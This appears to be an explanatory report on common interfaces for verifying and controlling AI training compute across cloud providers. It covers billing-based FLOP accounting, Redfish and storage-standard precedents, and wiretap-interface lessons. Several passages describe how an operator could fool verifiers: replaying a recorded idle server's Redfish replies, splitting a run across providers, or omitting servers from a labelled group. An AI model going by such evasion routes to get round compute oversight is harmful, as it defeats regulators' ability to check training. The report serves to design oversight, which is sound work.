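# Standard Interfaces for Verifying and Controlling AI Training Compute across Cloud Providers

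## What a common interface for overseeing AI compute would do

A common interface for overseeing AI compute is a proposed technical standard that would let an outside auditor or regulator see what a large AI training run is doing, check that this information is true, and limit or stop the run, whichever company's data centre hosts it. Compute means computing power and the hardware that supplies it. Interest in such a standard grew as governments began to attach legal duties to the amount of compute used to train an AI model. These duties are meaningful only if someone measures the compute, and the companies that hold the measurements each record them in their own way.

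### Training runs and the companies that host them

Training is the stage at which an AI model learns from a large body of data. Training the biggest models takes thousands of AI chips, often tens of thousands. These are processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A fast network connects the chips so they work as one machine. Each chip does a share of the calculation and keeps exchanging intermediate results with the others until the run ends, weeks or months later. Runs have been getting longer, though Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, sees economic reasons to keep them under about nine months. A data centre that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, by Epoch AI's estimate, and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts.

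These clusters cost a lot up front, so many developers (the companies that train models) rent them from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure. Others, including Google and Meta, run their own.

For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) asked six commercial cloud providers what they know about their customers' work, and read providers' privacy policies. A provider knows the customer's name and payment details, the number and type of chips, and the hours of use, because it needs them for billing. It measures electricity and network traffic to keep the cluster running properly. Some providers also collect readings from inside the servers, such as how busy each chip is. Readings that chips and servers report about themselves are called telemetry.

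A provider normally does not see the customer's code, training data, or model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Providers design their systems to prevent this access, and their terms allow it only with the customer's permission, when the law compels it, or when the health of the cluster requires it. A provider can tell that a customer kept 20,000 chips busy for three months, and can usually make a reasonable guess that the job was training, but it cannot tell what data the customer used or what the resulting model can do.

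Some of this information is also easier to fake than the rest. A customer can lie about its name and address. It could also disguise its patterns of power use and network traffic, though this would probably reduce performance. It can hardly change the number of chip-hours on its bill, which is why many proposals start from billing records.

### FLOP, speed and thresholds

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A job's total FLOP measures how much computing it took, regardless of how long it ran. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures speed. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in the number format most common in training.

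Real jobs run below peak speed because chips wait for data and for each other. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a job achieves, and Heim and colleagues assume 34 per cent for a very large run. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies to a training run or model. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

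The quantities combine in one line:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

How often an overseer gets a reading matters about as much as what the reading contains. At 34 per cent utilisation, 20,000 H100s perform about 6.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s and reach 10^25 FLOP in 17 days. If the whole of New Carlisle could work on one job at the same utilisation, which is a generous assumption, it would reach that total in about twelve hours. A quarterly report would then still be useful as a record, but nobody could use it to step in.

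A regulator could oversee five training runs above 10^25 FLOP with visits and spreadsheets, but two hundred would need something closer to a machine-readable feed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed that threshold by the end of 2028.

### Reading and control

Three parties would use the interface. The developer trains the model. The operator runs the chips, and may be a cloud provider or a developer with its own data centre. The verifier, which may be an auditor, a regulator or a treaty body, checks claims about compute on behalf of everyone else. Writers on treaties often call the party under inspection the "Prover". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, describes a problem in which a cluster's operator must prove to the verifier that the cluster ran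 no undeclared workloads. A declared workload is a computation that the operator or developer has told the verifier about.

The interface would have two functions, reading and control. Reading gives the verifier information from the operator about how many chips a job uses, for how long, and what kind of job it is. It also has to give the verifier grounds for believing that information. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of oversight methods for AI models in use, distinguishes monitoring, which gives a regulator a report of what happened, from verification, which shows the regulator that the report is true. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement.

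Most monitoring of AI compute today goes no further than company reports. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that companies supply themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. In late November 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of training for its next model back by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both dates. The newsletter is hostile to Anthropic but accepts that the company probably did delay something. Its complaint is still valid, because no outsider has an instrument that would show whether the chips started work in November.

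One way to oversee compute is bookkeeping, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes for treaties. If the verifier knows how many chips an operator has, and the operator says that nearly all of them ran nearly all the time, the verifier can estimate the total chip-hours used. The operator must then declare workloads that account for that total, and the verifier has reason to question any unexplained hours. The method depends on an accurate chip count, because an operator could pass the test while cheating with chips in a building the verifier doesn't know about.

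To control a job, a party with the authority to do so sends an order to the operator, whose systems then cap, slow, pause or stop the job. Cloud providers already have much of what this requires. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, a paper on foreign access to restricted chips, notes that a provider supplies computing power only from moment to moment, so it can restrict a customer or shut off access at any stage.

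Reading and control may not belong in one interface. A false reading leads to an investigation, while a mistaken stop can ruin a training run that cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and a channel that can halt training is an attractive target for theft. Heim and colleagues also want the two kept distinct, because a decision to cut someone off may rest on police intelligence, and a violation that shows up in the records may deserve a fine instead. An operator could reasonably accept reading and refuse control. Current industry proposals tend to cover only reading. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out how the company divides its compute among uses, with a plan for outside evaluators to check the figures.

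### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Much of the later writing on cloud oversight draws on *Governing Through the Cloud*, which compares cloud providers to banks and airlines. Banks must identify their customers, keep records and act on suspicious transfers; airlines must check passengers and refuse some of them. Governments rely on these firms because each already deals with many of the people the rules cover. A cloud provider is in a similar position between AI developers and the state, and it would need to watch only the few customers that rent enough chips to train a leading model. Heim and colleagues gave providers four roles.

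| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility, as Heim and colleagues judged it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models, weights and customer data from theft | Adequate against opportunistic attackers, inadequate against expert and well-funded ones |
| Record keeper | Keep records of customers and their usage, and share them when the law requires | High, since providers already do this for billing |
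| Verifier | Check who the customer is, what kind of job is running and how much compute it takes | Likely for those checks; finer details of code or data stay out of reach unless the provider looks inside |
| Enforcer | Limit or cut off customers who break the rules | High for whole accounts, not yet possible for a single model |

An interface would read data for record keeping and verifying, and control compute for enforcing. Securing is mostly the provider's internal responsibility, but it matters for any interface that carries commercially sensitive data.

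*Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider confirms that notice before it grants access to the chips. The board calls this technically feasible but does not address the politics.

The 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues used the Biden administration's Executive Order 14110, which asked cloud providers to report on foreign customers, as its worked example, but the Trump administration revoked that order in January 2025. A more serious difficulty is that providers are not neutral. Google trains its own models on its own chips, and Anthropic and OpenAI have close financial ties to the companies that host them. Heim and colleagues write of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in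 such cases, and suggest outside scrutiny, whistleblower schemes and possibly licences for the providers themselves. They use "verifier" to mean a provider that checks its customers, but an outside verifier has to be able to check the provider as well.

### Why one provider's records are not enough

A cloud provider's billing records cover only its own services. They do not cover a developer's private data centre, Ansari notes, and nobody adds them up across providers. A developer can stay under a threshold by splitting a run among several accounts or clouds, so that each job appears too small to report. Money launderers similarly break one large deposit into many small ones.

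Heim and colleagues doubted that splitting a training run across providers would be practical. They reasoned that each generation of models needs about ten times the compute of the one before, so if the threshold sits just above current models, a developer would need more than ten large providers to hide a next-generation model. That was sensible in 2024 but looks weaker now. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms (reported by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). If a leading model needs only one and a half times the threshold, a developer can hide it by using two providers.

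Pooling the records would help, but the records do not match. No major provider publishes exactly how it allocates, measures and bills usage. Some customers rent servers by the second and others reserve them for months. The chips also differ. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies record every workload in chip-hours, and its sample log includes two generations of Nvidia chip, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. An hour on one of these chips is equivalent to several on another, so someone has to set the conversion rates.

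Even simple compute estimates can differ depending on their assumptions. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 FLOP takes around 60,000 H100s 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. With the same chips and utilisation, and a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, the formula above gives about 57 days. The difference presumably comes from a lower assumed speed per chip or from deliberate caution, and either would be defensible. But a verifier with reports from four providers, each using its own defensible assumptions, could not tell an honest discrepancy of this size from a hidden training run. Heim and colleagues accordingly call standardised reporting crucial for any check that spans several providers.

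The need for a common interface is no longer hypothetical. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 that commits them to independent outside audits. The labs have agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The accord concerns model safety more than counting chips, and *Trump's AI Accord*, in The National Law Review, notes that it sets no detailed technical standard for what auditors must test. An auditor who wants to know how much compute went into a model will therefore have to accept whatever format each company offers.

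### The parts of an interface

A working interface would need seven parts. The first is a record of who used which chips and for how long, in units that everyone shares. The second is workload recognition, which uses telemetry or physical traces such as power draw to tell training from other jobs when nobody has declared the job or the declaration is in doubt. The third is attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which hardware and software is running. The fourth is independent checking, which tests a declared workload without trusting the operator. In re-execution, for instance, a data centre that both sides trust reruns part of the computation and compares the results. The fifth is a way to link the parts of a run split across providers without exposing one company's business to another. The sixth is a way to limit or stop a run. The seventh is legal authority, which settles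 who may inspect, who may give orders, and what happens to a company that refuses.

Researchers have proposals for every one of these parts, and published standards touch on some of them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026), for example, give auditors procedures for judging a provider's security, privacy and compliance controls, but not for establishing how much computing a customer did. As of early December 2026, no published standard appears to cover all the parts. Several parts also need more engineering work. Ansari rates billing records as deployable now, but finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as meters built into the chips, are the least mature. The closest working precedents are older server management standards, such as Redfish, which let one program read and configure servers from many different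 makers.

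## What storage and server management standards achieved, and where the comparison fails

A company that bought storage from three makers and servers from four used to need separate management software for nearly every brand. To address this, the Storage Networking Industry Association (SNIA) wrote standards for storage, and DMTF, formerly the Distributed Management Task Force, wrote them for servers. Makers adopted both sets of standards, but the two industry associations had much less success when they later tried to standardise cloud services.

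### Why the industry wrote them

SNIA published the first version of its Storage Management Initiative Specification, or SMI-S, in 2003. Large companies kept their data on storage area networks, in which many servers share a pool of disks, and each maker's equipment had its own programming interface. Computerworld's *SNIA publishes storage interoperability standard* describes years of "foot-dragging" by makers before they agreed on a 350-page text. An analyst at the payments company First Data told the magazine that he just wanted a baseline, without all the detail in the makers' own interfaces. SMI-S provided roughly that. It covered common jobs such as dividing storage into pools but left out special features such as remote troubleshooting, and companies went on exchanging private interfaces for those.

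SNIA's chair urged hundreds of customers at a conference to insist on SMI-S when they bought equipment. *First SMI-S Conformant Products Announced* (Akin, 2004) reports that by April 2004 more than 100 products from 14 companies had passed SNIA's tests, and that an executive at Nielsen Media Research planned to make conformance an important part of the company's requests to suppliers. SMI-S later became an international standard, and SNIA's *Storage Management Initiative Specification (SMI-S) Releases* lists an edition dated 2021. SNIA now files it under completed standards.

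Servers already had a common interface, the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), but it covered only basics such as switching a machine on or reading a temperature. According to DMTF, makers put everything else into extensions that did not work on other brands, so customers made do with fewer functions or, increasingly, wrote their own tools. The problem grew as data centres filled with large numbers of simple servers. DMTF (2015) released the replacement, Redfish 1.0, on 4 August 2015. Dell, HP, Intel, Lenovo, Microsoft and Supermicro were among the companies that led the work. SNIA followed in 2016 with Swordfish, which extends Redfish to storage and uses the same interface.

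### The parts of a management standard

The core of a management standard is its data model, an agreed list of the kinds of component in the equipment and the facts to record about each. The kinds in Redfish include processors, memory, drives, network ports and power supplies. Each has a published schema, a file that fixes the name and type of every field, so a program can read the fields the same way on any manufacturer's server. SMI-S took its data model, the Common Information Model, from DMTF.

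Redfish uses HTTPS, the protocol that carries secure web pages, for requests and replies, and sends its replies in JSON, a plain text format that most programming languages can read. Every object has an address, and a program uses GET requests to read the object, PATCH requests to change it, and POST requests to trigger operations such as a restart. In most servers, a small separate processor called the baseboard management controller handles these requests, so they work even when the main operating system has crashed.

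DMTF's *Redfish Specification* (2025) separates the transport from the data model and gives each its own version numbers, so DMTF can add a new type of memory chip to the model without changing how programs connect. The *Redfish Schema Bundle Readme* (2026) lists 39 releases, between August 2015 and April 2026, of the schemas that define the model.

Users also have to log in, and their role determines what they can do. RackHD, an open-source tool for managing servers, has built-in roles. A ReadOnly account can view everything but change only its own settings. An Operator account can configure the equipment, and an Administrator account can also manage other users.

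Finally, DMTF offers free conformance tests. Some check a server's replies against the schemas and its network behaviour against the specification. Another checks whether a server supports everything on a given list, which DMTF calls an interoperability profile. Buyers need such a list because much of Redfish is optional. The specification states that "Interoperable does not mean identical," and two compliant servers may offer quite different readings.

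### Asking a server for its power reading

Suppose an administrator wants to know how much electricity a server is using. Lenovo's *GET – Power management properties*, a page of the company's server documentation, gives the request and a sample reply. The administrator's program sends a GET request to the server's management controller, at the path `/redfish/v1/Chassis/1/Power`. The path leads to version 1 of the protocol, then to the first chassis (the server's physical enclosure), then to its power data. The reply is several hundred lines long, and these are some of its fields:

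| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| PowerConsumedWatts (whole server) | 381 | Power in use now |
| PowerCapacityWatts | 1,800 | Power available to the server |
| MaxConsumedWatts | 359 | Highest reading in the last minute |
| LimitInWatts | null | No power cap in force |
| PowerConsumedWatts (processors) | 0 | Power the processors are using now |

In the sample reply, the server is using 381 watts, but its highest reading in the last minute is 359. The power supply takes in 381 watts and puts out 353, so one field probably measures power entering the supply and the other measures it after conversion losses. The reply also lists the processors as using zero watts, although it marks them as enabled and healthy. Presumably the sample machine has no working sensor for them. A check against the schema would still accept this reply, because zero is a valid number of watts.

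None of this matters much to an administrator. But a verifier who adds up thousands of readings would need a rule for handling the seven per cent difference that comes from where the meter sits, and an explanation for any reading of zero.

An administrator can use the same object to cap the server's power by writing a number into LimitInWatts, and can remove the cap by writing null. Lenovo hides this field on its lower-tier systems and some other models, so a program can't count on finding it.

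A server's power reading is no longer always in the same place. DMTF has deprecated the Power schema in favour of a newer one, and some firmware now reports total power in another object, EnvironmentMetrics. OpenBMC's *Add PowerWatts for EnvironmentMetrics*, a change to widely shared open-source firmware for management controllers, omits the figure without returning an error if it finds no suitable sensor. That is sensible for a manager's dashboard, but an inspector would want to know why the number was missing.

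### Asking about a training run

Redfish has no address where an auditor could request information about a training run. It arranges its objects in a tree that follows the physical layout of the equipment, so it assigns addresses to components such as a chassis but not to jobs. A request to an invented address such as `/redfish/v1/TrainingRuns/1` would return a "not found" error.

The auditor could query every server instead. A run on 20,000 H100s occupies 2,500 servers at eight chips each, and a program could easily collect a power reading from every server each minute. The readings would not identify the customer or show whether the servers were training one model or fifty. That information is in the operator's scheduling software, which assigns jobs to machines and which Redfish does not cover.

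Redfish can be extended to some extent. A client can define an aggregate, a group of machines to handle together, and manufacturers may add their own objects to the standard ones. An operator could put all the servers of one training run into an aggregate and label it, but the label would be only the operator's claim. If the operator left out 500 servers, the remaining 2,000 would still return valid readings, and nothing in those readings would reveal the missing ones.

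DMTF may extend Redfish further beyond equipment. Its August 2025 newsletter marking ten years of Redfish lists workloads among the areas where support is expanding (DMTF, 2025), and StorageNewsletter reports broader support for AI accelerators in the 2025.3 release. So far, the additions mostly concern equipment. The April 2026 release adds newer types of high-bandwidth memory, more detail on coolant connectors and data on power supplied over network cables, but nothing that resembles a training job.

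Security standards have a similar gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveyed widely used standards, including those of the US standards agency NIST, and found that they still need definitions of training runs, model weights and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) as assets to protect.

A training run would be hard to add to these standards because it differs from the objects they describe. A storage system creates, numbers and eventually deletes each storage volume, a portion of disk space that a server treats as a single drive, so it always has a record of the volume. A training run exists mainly in the plans of the people who ordered it. They may pause it for a week, restart it from a checkpoint with different settings, or move it to other chips. If they abandon a first attempt after a month, someone has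 to decide whether that month counts as part of the run. A standard could settle such cases by rule, for example by grouping all the computation that went into one set of final weights, but the operator's machines could not apply that rule by themselves. The developer would have to declare which jobs belonged together, and the verifier would need some way to check.

### Who wanted the standards

Server makers have widely adopted Redfish. Dell's guide to its server management controller documents a Redfish interface, which the company promised when the standard came out. ADMIN Magazine's *Redfish standard as a replacement for IPMI Chassis Management* found that Supermicro and HPE were already shipping it, though software to use it was still scarce. Contributors to the current specification include engineers from Alibaba, Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Nvidia.

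Storage and server management standards did not bring full uniformity. In a 2024 talk, *Standards-based Management from SNIA*, Ahlvers described administrators who must look after a growing mix of devices and networks, "each with its own management standard and model". Ahlvers is an Intel engineer who chairs SNIA's storage management work, so this is an insider's view after two decades of effort.

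Attempts to let customers rent and manage machines in the same way from any cloud provider were less successful. The Open Grid Forum started its Open Cloud Computing Interface (OCCI) in 2010. SNIA wrote the Cloud Data Management Interface (CDMI) for storing and managing data in the cloud. DMTF wrote the Cloud Infrastructure Management Interface (CIMI) for the machines, storage and networks that a provider rents out, and it also became an international standard. Even a successful CIMI would have been little use for overseeing training because, according to ISO's *Cloud Infrastructure Management Interface (CIMI) Model and RESTful HTTP-based Protocol* (2015), it does not cover the applications that customers run on the rented equipment.

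There was a reasonable case for optimism at the time. *Using Open Standards for Interoperability* (2012) argued that providers could keep customers through good service and fair prices, and that common standards would bring governments, banks and health-care companies into the cloud. Critics replied that large providers would resist standards because they benefit when customers cannot easily leave. *A Cloud Computing Survey* (2013) was more pessimistic, observing that the largest providers relied mostly on proprietary software and predicting that many standards would fail for lack of implementations.

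The more pessimistic view proved more accurate. OCCI's implementations were proofs of concept. DMTF says its cloud initiative has "finished its work" and gone quiet, and its newest CIMI documents date from 2016. CDMI is still on SNIA's list of current standards, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell storage through their own interfaces. Some developers copied the market leader. Eucalyptus, open-source software for building private clouds, reproduced the interface of Amazon's machine rental service, though *Research Agenda in Cloud Technologies* (2010) noted that only a few other providers had used it by then.

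Redfish and CIMI both came from DMTF, and both describe equipment through a data model that programs reach over the web. The most likely reason they fared differently is that the big cloud companies want the servers they buy or have made to behave alike across suppliers, but benefit from making the cloud services they sell different from their competitors'. Microsoft helped lead the work on Redfish and told DMTF in 2015 that it was already writing the code to support it.

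An oversight interface would require these companies to standardise the part of their business where they have resisted uniformity, without pressure from customers to do so. First Data and Nielsen could threaten to buy storage elsewhere, but a developer shopping for chips has no reason to favour the provider that reports more to regulators, and some would favour the one that reports less. Redfish's design principles also work against the idea, since DMTF avoids functions that only a small percentage of users value. Demand for oversight has to come from a law or a treaty, or perhaps from governments that buy a lot of cloud services and could write reporting requirements into their contracts. Such contracts would bind only providers that want government business, but that includes most of the big ones.

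Brokers may also offer a way around the providers' reluctance. *The Sky Above The Clouds* (2022) argues that there are too many interfaces for a universal cloud standard to be feasible, that the dominant providers would refuse one, and that it would stifle innovation. The paper instead proposes brokers, which are programs that translate a customer's request into a form each cloud accepts. Providers need not agree to take part, because a broker sends jobs through interfaces they already offer. A regulator could commission similar translators for the usage records of four or five large providers, which might be quicker than waiting for a standard. However, a broker has only a customer's access, so a verifier would still need the developer's permission or a legal right to look, and the billing data would still depend on each provider's own definitions.

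The Cloud Auditing Data Federation format, a retired DMTF cloud standard published in 2014, came closer to what a verifier needs than CIMI did. It gave audit events a common form, so that records from several providers could be merged and compared. Parts of the open-source cloud platform OpenStack use it. It was designed for security auditing and did not measure how much computing anyone did, but it would be a useful starting point for anyone drafting a shared record for AI compute.

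### Owners and suspects

The main difference between server management and oversight is who benefits from a false reading. A storage administrator wants true readings, because if the software reports a failing disk as healthy, the administrator's own company loses data. SMI-S and Redfish were not designed to catch an owner who lies, since that owner would be deceiving only himself. Their security features use encryption and logins to protect the owner against outsiders.

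An operator under inspection controls the management controllers, their firmware, the network and the user accounts, which is almost everything between the hardware and the verifier. Faking a Redfish service takes little skill. DMTF distributes two software testing tools, the Redfish Mockup Creator, which copies all of a real server's replies into a folder, and the Redfish Mockup Server, which returns them on request. A dishonest operator could use them to record an idle server and replay its readings while the real one trained a model. A verifier who saw only the replies would have trouble telling the difference, at least until the unchanging numbers looked odd, and a slightly better program would vary them.

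Redfish offers a partial remedy, an action that fetches signed measurements from a component as a form of attestation, but the signature does not show that the operator has disclosed all the chips.

The comparison also fails on who bears the loss from a mistake. An owner who deletes the wrong storage volume bears the loss and so has a strong reason to be careful. If a regulator wrongly stops a rented training run, the developer loses the work and the provider may breach its contract, while the regulator loses only some reputation. Management software was not designed to account for third parties' interests when carrying out an order, so the safeguards for stop commands must come from another source.

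The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a break-in to the management systems of an AI data centre can spread across a whole cluster, and it recommends giving those systems the highest level of protection and isolating their network. Its analysis covers data centres with a single owner and a single tenant. A shared cloud has more parties to protect, and a regulator's login to the management network would give intruders another possible way in. It would be safer for reports to travel outward only. Redfish already supports a basic form of this, in which a client subscribes to events and the server sends messages to an outside address. An operator could forward a narrow set of readings to the verifier in the same way, without giving it a login.

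### What carries over

The comparison is still useful, mostly as a guide to writing such standards. A schema would give usage records the same meaning across providers if it also specified how to measure each quantity. Lenovo's sample reply shows how easily two honestly reported fields can disagree when a standard leaves this unspecified.

Versioning carries over to AI compute almost unchanged. New AI chips appear every year, and a regulator's software should not break each time. DMTF has kept Redfish in use for over a decade by changing the data model while keeping the transport the same, although old addresses fall out of use, as happened with the Power schema. A compute rule written into law would need to specify which version of the definitions applies, and for how long.

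The interoperability profile may be the most useful piece. Redfish makes many fields optional, which makes it easier for manufacturers to adopt but would undermine oversight, since an operator could comply fully while omitting the one reading that matters. A regulator could write a profile that makes the fields it needs mandatory, and a test program would then show automatically whether a provider's interface supplied them. Like SNIA's badge on a storage product, passing the test would not show that the values were true.

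Role-based permissions would let a verifier hold a read-only account, while a separate role, held by fewer people, would carry any power to limit or stop a run. In ordinary management software, however, the owner's administrators create the accounts and can delete them. A verifier needs an account that the operator cannot quietly remove or restrict, or at least one whose removal sets off an alarm elsewhere.

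Providers might also take some comfort from how storage and network makers handled trade secrets. Ahlvers's *Why Storage Management Standards Matter in Complex Virtualized Environments* describes a framework, built on Redfish and Swordfish, for managing the high-speed networks inside data centres. The framework gives every maker's network the same outward functions but leaves the methods that make each one work well proprietary. A cloud provider could likewise keep its scheduling software secret and still produce a standard record of who used which chips.

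### Wiretap interfaces

Telephone companies have long had an interface that more closely resembles oversight, because the state requires it and an outside authority receives the data. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires carriers to build networks that can isolate a person's communications and deliver them to investigators who have a court order. In Europe, the standards body ETSI publishes specifications for handing over intercepted calls and data. Carriers had little commercial reason to offer these capabilities, so the demand came from the law, whereas the demand for SMI-S came from customers.

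The comparison with wiretap standards has limits too. A carrier gains little by falsifying a suspect's phone calls, so these standards also lack good safeguards against an operator who cheats. A warrant names a target in advance, while a verifier looking for an undeclared training run does not know which customer to investigate.

The history of wiretapping standards is most useful as a warning about security. In 2004 and 2005, intruders planted software in Vodafone Greece's exchanges that switched on the built-in interception functions, and listened in on about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, US authorities disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into several American carriers and copied information subject to court-ordered surveillance requests. A thief would learn far less from a compute interface that passed on only chip counts, hours and power readings than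 from a phone call, though a rival lab or a foreign government would still like to know when a competitor's next big training run began. An interface that could reach code or training data would be a much more valuable target.

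## Usage records and the counting of compute

The simplest part of a common interface is a shared usage record, a list of who used which chips and for how long. It needs no new hardware or access to a customer's code, because cloud providers already collect most of the contents for billing. Agreeing on definitions is the hard part, because two providers can log the same job honestly and still report totals that differ by a factor of two.

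### What providers already log

According to Heim and colleagues, some providers meter the data that moves in and out of a cluster, in addition to the chip types, chip counts and hours on their bills. The traffic records can help auditors, because heavy traffic with machines outside the cluster during a training run may mean that those machines took part in it.

Billing logs show how much a customer could have computed. A customer that reserves 10,000 chips for 90 days and leaves them idle pays about as much as one that trains a model on them. Heim and colleagues therefore distinguish a theoretical compute budget, which a provider calculates from peak speed and rental time, from an empirical one based on measurements. The measurements can come from instruction counters inside each chip or from the traffic between a chip and its memory. Power consumption is a cruder guide, because it rises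 when a chip is working but not in proportion to the arithmetic. Even a good measurement gives only an upper limit for a single training run, since some of the operations will have gone to other work.

The theoretical figure is often enough to decide which customers deserve attention, because a customer whose entire rental could not reach the threshold cannot have crossed it using that provider alone.

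### From chip-hours to FLOP

An auditor turns a bill into a FLOP total by multiplying each chip's peak FLOP/s by utilisation, active seconds and the number of chips. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip peaks at 10^15 FLOP/s, about the speed of an H100, and the job achieves 35 per cent of that. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 × 10,000, or about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly three times the EU's threshold of 10^25.

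The bill gives the chip count and the hours. Two records kept in good faith can still differ on peak speed and utilisation, as these variations on the same 90-day job show.

| 10,000 chips for 90 days | Peak FLOP/s per chip | Utilisation | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit numbers | 10^15 | 35% | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Same, lower utilisation | 10^15 | 30% | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Same, higher utilisation | 10^15 | 50% | 3.9 × 10^25 |
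| H100, 8-bit numbers | 2 × 10^15 | 35% | 5.4 × 10^25 |
| A100 (older Nvidia chip), 16-bit | 3.12 × 10^14 | 35% | 8.5 × 10^24 |
| Blackwell (newer Nvidia chip), 16-bit | 2.5 × 10^15 | 35% | 6.8 × 10^25 |

The assumed utilisation makes no legal difference in the EU for 10,000 H100s, because every estimate of their total is above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The assumption matters for 4,000 H100s, which in 90 days would exceed the threshold at 35 per cent utilisation (1.09 × 10^25 FLOP) but not at 30 per cent (0.93 × 10^25 FLOP).

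The word "utilisation" can mislead. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool uses it for the share of time in which a chip was running anything at all, so a chip can show 100 per cent while doing arithmetic at 35 per cent of its peak speed. A provider that put the tool's figure into the formula would report 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the 10,000-chip job, almost three times the correct amount.

The number format matters because chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The EU AI Act's definition of a floating-point operation doesn't depend on the length of the number, so a developer that switches a run to 8-bit arithmetic could double its count without getting a better model. US export rules avoid this problem by rating chips on speed multiplied by number length, which gives an H100 about the same score in either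 format. A usage record could state the format and leave how to weight it to the law.

Even the number of chips can be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 combines two Blackwell GPUs with a CPU, so a log entry for 1,000 hours of GB200 could mean 1,000 GPU-hours or 2,000.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguities in how compute is counted can become loopholes in laws that use compute thresholds. They propose seven principles for an accounting standard that would be hard to game, give consistent results across companies and countries, and not discourage developers from reducing risk. The last aim is difficult because counting the compute used to test a model for dangers gives a developer close to the threshold a reason to test less, while excluding it gives the developer a reason to describe other work as testing.

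### A sample record

A shared record needs enough fields for an outsider to recalculate the compute used. It should also state how the chips were connected, because 10,000 scattered chips would struggle to train a large model that the same number could train on one fast network. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists device connections, memory and operations per second among the things a verifier could measure. The record below is an example with an invented customer.

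| Field | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Version of the record format | 1.0 |
| Provider and site | Provider A, site 3 |
| Customer | Example Labs Ltd, with its legal owner |
| Chips | 10,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs on one network |
| Start and end | 1 March to 30 May 2026 (90 days) |
| Billed chip-hours | 21,600,000 |
| Active chip-hours | 20,900,000 |
| Number format and peak speed | 16-bit, 10^15 FLOP/s per chip |
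| Utilisation | 35% of peak speed |
| Source of the utilisation figure | Counters on the chips |
| Average speed while active | 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Total | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Purpose | Training, as stated by the customer |

The total is slightly below the worked example's 2.7 × 10^25 because the chips were active for only 97 per cent of the hours the customer paid for. The other 700,000 chip-hours probably went on repairs and restarts, and a verifier could ask about them.

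The record needs a separate field for the source of the utilisation figure, so that a verifier can tell a 35 measured by the provider from a 35 entered as a default. It includes the average speed because Heim and colleagues want providers to report the rate as well as the total. If a developer split a run between two providers, its speed at each would still be that of a very large run.

The job's purpose is only what the customer reports, and a verifier who doubts it would have to check signals from the job, such as its power use. The record has no fields for code, training data or the model's name, because the compute count does not depend on them.

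### Auditing what a provider supplied

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an audit that would use records much like this one. US export controls limit who may buy advanced AI chips, but a company that cannot buy them might rent them from a foreign cloud provider. The US could therefore one day allow chip sales to such providers on condition that they cap the FLOP they supply to certain customers. A "compute provisioning audit" would check that providers kept to the cap. As of July 2026, the export rules did not regulate cloud access directly, though a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give that power to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls.

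For the audit, the provider gathers its allocation logs and its billing or usage records for the period, links them to each customer's identifier, and adds any telemetry it has, such as utilisation or power draw. It then calculates the compute used with the formula above. If it has not measured utilisation, it can multiply the billed chip-hours by a default rate or estimate the work from power consumption. The provider then adds up all of a customer's jobs and compares the result with the total chip-hours on the customer's bill. If the jobs account for fewer hours than the bill, some jobs are probably missing. Twice a year, the provider sends BIS or an accredited auditor each customer's FLOP total, with the supporting billing and utilisation records.

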